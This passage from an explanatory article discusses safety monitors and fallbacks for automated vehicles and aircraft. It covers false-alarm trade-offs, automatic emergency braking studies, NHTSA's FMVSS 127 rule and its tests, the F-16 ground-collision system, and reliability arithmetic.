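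Real emergencies are rare, which adds to the pressure to make a monitor raise fewer alarms. If a network makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours and the monitor raises a false alarm every 28 hours, passengers and test engineers would experience about 360 false alarms for each real emergency. Uber's system in Tempe suppressed braking for one second because of the same concern about false alarms. In the runway study, the combined monitors rejected correct output on 31 per cent of images.

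### What automatic emergency braking prevents

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the most widely used collision monitor on the road. It checks a human driver instead of a neural network, and it brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has braked too little or not at all.

The largest study of the effect of automatic emergency braking (AEB) comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool data through the non-profit MITRE. The study combined equipment data for 98 million vehicles with police reports of 21.2 million crashes, according to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025). MITRE's *PARTS partnering to advance traffic safety* (2025) reports that vehicles with AEB had 49 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes. The reduction grew from 46 per cent for 2015–2017 models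 to 52 per cent for 2021–2023 models. A later analysis, PARTS's *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury*, found up to 60 per cent fewer rear-end crashes with injuries.

The benefit for pedestrians is much less certain. MITRE estimates a 9 per cent reduction in single-vehicle frontal crashes with "non-motorists", who include cyclists as well as pedestrians. IIHS had estimated 25 to 27 per cent for pedestrian crashes. The studies counted different crashes, so both may be right. Darkness probably limits the benefit, since 77 per cent of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and IIHS found that several systems that worked well in daylight did poorly at night.

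AEB is therefore worth having, but it is far less effective than the monitor in the earlier aircraft example. That monitor missed one dangerous command in 10,000, while AEB fails to prevent about half of front-to-rear crashes. Some of those crashes happen on slippery roads or at speeds where braking late would not be enough. A monitor with more sensors and permission to act earlier could prevent more crashes, but acting earlier would also cause more false alarms.

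### Complaints about unneeded braking

In May 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into false braking on certain Freightliner lorries after 18 complaints. Some lorries had come to a complete stop in the travel lane with nothing in front of them. NHTSA did not report any crashes caused by the false braking, according to Land Line's *Opponents to AEB mandate point to false activation reports*. The investigation was still open in November 2026, as Land Line's *NHTSA* reported. Drivers commenting on a proposed AEB rule for heavy vehicles described braking triggered by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on a bend. (Land Line is the magazine of a truckers' association that has criticised the technology, but NHTSA itself acknowledged in the proposal that some systems occasionally brake without cause.)

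Cars have the same problem. In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of unexpected braking, six of which alleged a collision with minor injuries. In 2024 it widened the inquiry to almost three million cars.

These complaints show that the problem exists but not how often it occurs. Most drivers whose car brakes briefly for a shadow will not write to a regulator, and some who do may have overlooked a real hazard. Nobody outside the manufacturers knows how many hours the cars drove between such events. The crash reductions only partly account for crashes caused by false braking. A vehicle that brakes for nothing may be struck from behind, and a count of the vehicles that strike others would not attribute that crash to the braking vehicle's AEB.

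### The US rule and its false-activation tests

In May 2024 NHTSA adopted a standard, FMVSS 127, that requires AEB on all new cars and light trucks. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) estimates that the standard will save at least 362 lives a year. Vehicles must avoid touching a stopped vehicle from up to 80 km/h without the driver's help, and from up to 100 km/h if the driver brakes too weakly. They must also avoid pedestrian dummies in daylight and darkness.

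Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow some failed runs, for example by requiring a car to pass only five out of seven. NHTSA refused because the tests take place in ideal conditions, so a single contact is a failure. Honda objected that the night tests exceed what its cameras can reliably recognise and would lead to excessive false activations. NHTSA answered that other combinations of sensors could meet the requirements, and that at least one of six 2023 models had met them all. Honda's concern about false activations still applies to camera-based systems, because unless the cameras or the network improve, engineers can detect more dark figures only by accepting weaker evidence that a figure is there.

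The standard includes two tests for unneeded braking:

- The car drives at 80 km/h towards a steel plate, 25 millimetres thick, lying flat in its lane. Road crews use such plates to cover trenches, and some sensors have mistaken them for obstacles.
- The car drives between two stationary vehicles in the lanes on either side, with a gap of 4.5 metres between them.

In both tests, AEB may not add 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more of deceleration to any braking by the driver. That is roughly a quarter of full braking on a dry road. Consumer Reports asked for a limit of zero, but NHTSA replied that weaker braking is hard to measure and unlikely to cause a crash.

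Suppliers objected that a manufacturer could program a car to pass any specific test. NHTSA accepts that its two tests for false braking are only a baseline, and warns that it may treat excessive false braking as a safety defect. The tests exclude rain, fog and driving towards or away from a low sun. The car also must not pass under a bridge or overhead sign during the tests, so they would not reveal a system that brakes for the shadow of an overpass.

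Two scenarios also cannot establish the rate of false alarms. By the zero-failure rule given earlier, showing that a car brakes without cause less than once in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours of driving without a false alarm. NHTSA considered requiring cars to store data whenever AEB reduced the speed by more than 20 km/h, which could have helped to measure the rate on the road. Volkswagen replied that investigators would usually need the camera images to judge whether the braking was justified, and that most current vehicles could not store them. NHTSA dropped the idea. It also decided not to require manufacturers to keep records showing that they had followed ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 to prevent false braking.

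eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* does not let drivers permanently switch off automatic emergency braking (AEB), even if false alarms annoy them. Only police vehicles may have a control to deactivate it, although AEB may also switch off in a few modes, such as towing. Otherwise, it must return to its compliant setting each time the driver starts the car.

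The compliance date is still 1 September 2029, with one more year for small manufacturers, but NHTSA wants to change it. In November 2024, NHTSA amended the standard to clarify the warning signals and correct an error in one pedestrian test, and denied the industry's other requests. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025) postponed the effective date of those amendments in January 2025. The same month, the carmakers' association asked a federal court to review the standard, but the case has been on hold since February 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

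On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadlines to September 2031 and September 2032. The title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading because the change is not final. The public has 60 days from publication to comment. NHTSA says that 2025 models still have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, and it has asked for data on false braking and its risks. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

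### How the F-16 avoids false alarms

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System shows how far engineers can reduce false alarms when they make it a priority. The US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin required the system, in order of importance, to do no harm, avoid impeding the pilot, and prevent collisions. If the system lacks reliable data about the aircraft's position or the terrain, it should do nothing rather than risk a dangerous manoeuvre. The pilot can also override it.

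The timing rule follows from the second requirement. Fighter pilots deliberately fly low, so they would soon switch off a system that intervened whenever the ground was close. In flight tests, pilots diving towards the ground started pulling up about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still recover. If the system waits until less time than that remains, it won't interrupt anything an alert pilot would choose to do.

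An F-16 flying at 200 m/s in a 30-degree dive loses 100 metres of height per second. A pull-up at 5 g uses about 140 metres, plus whatever the aircraft loses while it rolls level and the pull-up takes effect. An alert pilot would start pulling up about 150 metres above the last possible point, and the system acts within those 150 metres.

In May 2016 a student pilot fainted in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dived from about 17,000 feet. His instructor, in another aircraft, was shouting at him over the radio to recover when the system rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft the system has saved would almost certainly have crashed without it, so the evidence for its benefit is stronger than a statistical comparison would provide.

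The design works partly because mountains don't move. A pedestrian or another aircraft may change direction, so a monitor has to act earlier. The design's priorities also depend on a competent pilot, who is usually conscious and able to avoid the ground if the system doesn't intervene in an uncertain case. A driverless car has nobody else to brake if the monitor over its network doesn't intervene.

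### Stopping a car

A car's simple fallback is to brake to a standstill, which it can usually do within a few seconds, but stopping is safe only if the traffic behind can stop too. Suppose two cars are driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 60 metres apart. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² for a false alarm and stops in 56 metres. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², so the rear car needs 120 metres to stop. It has only 116 metres, the 60-metre gap plus the front car's 56, so it hits the front car at about 24 km/h. If the front car had braked at 4 m/s², the rear car would have stopped with more than 50 metres to spare.

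A monitor can reduce the harm from false alarms by braking gently at first and harder only if the hazard remains. But if the obstacle is real, gentle braking uses up distance. Stopping from 30 m/s takes 56 more metres at 4 m/s² than at 8 m/s², so the monitor would have to detect the obstacle that much further away.

A stopped car may still be in danger. On a motorway it becomes an obstacle, and it should not stop at all on a level crossing or in front of a fire station. Pulling over to the roadside is usually better, but the car needs perception to steer across other lanes and find a clear space. If the monitor intervened because perception had failed, this fallback may rely on the faulty component.

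In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software wrongly registered a side collision, so the robotaxi began to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. Staying still would have been much safer here, although pulling over is a sensible response to many crashes.

A single cause can also trigger the fallback in many cars at once, and dozens of stopped cars can block ambulances where one would only be a nuisance. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the street. The software could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asked remote staff to confirm, and the requests piled up.

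Handing control to a human driver takes too long for most obstacles. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. At 20 m/s the car covers 200 metres in that time, well beyond the 75-metre range of the lidar described earlier. A driver can take over before the car leaves its operational design domain, for example at the end of a motorway, but the car has to handle a sudden obstacle without help.

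### Keeping an aircraft in the air

An aeroplane has to keep flying, so its fallback must also work in flight. (Some drones can hover or land almost anywhere, which makes them more like cars in this respect.)

During a landing, the usual fallback is a go-around, in which the aircraft breaks off the approach and climbs away. A pilot or conventional autopilot can fly it without seeing the runway, so it does not depend on the camera. A go-around uses extra fuel and time, and it returns the aircraft to the surrounding traffic. Airliners now go around on roughly one to three approaches in 1,000. A monitor that wrongly rejected 1 per cent of approaches would add ten go-arounds per 1,000, several times the current rate.

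Trying the approach again may not help. If the monitor rejected 10 per cent of approaches at random, only one aircraft in 1,000 would be rejected three times in a row. But if it rejected the first approach because of fog or a wet runway, conditions will probably be much the same fifteen minutes later. The aircraft then has to divert to another airport or use another navigation source, such as satellite navigation or the radio beams of an instrument landing system. If such a source is available and accurate enough, the manufacturer has to explain why the aircraft needs the network. One answer is that the camera serves airfields without landing beams, but the fallback is weakest at those airfields.

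For collision avoidance in the air, choosing a safe fallback manoeuvre also requires the other aircraft's position. A turn or climb chosen without it may lead towards the intruder or a third aircraft. Collins Aerospace's backup planner avoided this problem because the intruder broadcast its position. If only the camera can detect the intruder and the monitor rejects the camera's output, no automatic manoeuvre is known to be safe.

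A pilot can then take over if there is enough time. FAA guidance on mid-air collisions allows 12.5 seconds to see another aircraft, recognise the danger, decide what to do and change course. With the 30 seconds of warning assumed for the traffic detector, a monitor that rejects the network's output immediately leaves the pilot enough time, but one that waits 20 seconds for confirmation leaves only ten. A pilot who has watched the network fly correctly for hours may need longer than the guidance allows. Optimistic assumptions about reaction times can be dangerous, as they were when Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly correct MCAS.

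### How reliable the network still has to be

Even if the switching condition described earlier kept it safe, a robotaxi whose network constantly proposed dangerous actions would spend the day braking. The network has to be good enough to make interventions rare, and how rare depends on how dangerous the fallback is. A rough estimate of the accident rate is

λm + (λ + f)q,

where λ is the number of dangerous commands from the network per hour, m is the share of them that the monitor misses, f is the number of false alarms per hour and q is the chance that a fallback ends in an accident.

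In the earlier aircraft example, λ was one in 100,000 and m was one in 10,000, which gave the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a catastrophic failure. That calculation assumed a perfect fallback. If one fallback in 1,000 ends in a catastrophe, the network's errors add 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the limit. One false alarm every 1,000 hours adds another 10⁻⁶. To bring the fallback term down to 10⁻⁹, the monitor could intervene only once in a million hours, whether the intervention was justified or not. The network would have to be at least ten times more reliable than in the original example, and the monitor almost free of false alarms.

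The requirement is much easier to meet on the road. Suppose a robotaxi is allowed a tenth as many injury crashes per hour as human drivers, or one every 130,000 hours. If one fallback in 1,000 causes an injury, the car could fall back at most once every 130 hours, and only if fallbacks used the whole allowance. Passengers might find that annoying, but a careful design could achieve it.

The monitor's misses then set the stricter limit. If the monitor prevented half of the crashes that the network would otherwise cause, roughly as AEB does for front-to-rear crashes with human drivers, the network could cause no more than one injury crash every 65,000 hours on its own, which would make it about five times as safe as human drivers. If the monitor prevented 99 per cent of those crashes, the network could cause one every 1,300 hours, provided that the monitor braked unnecessarily no more than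 once every 130 hours.
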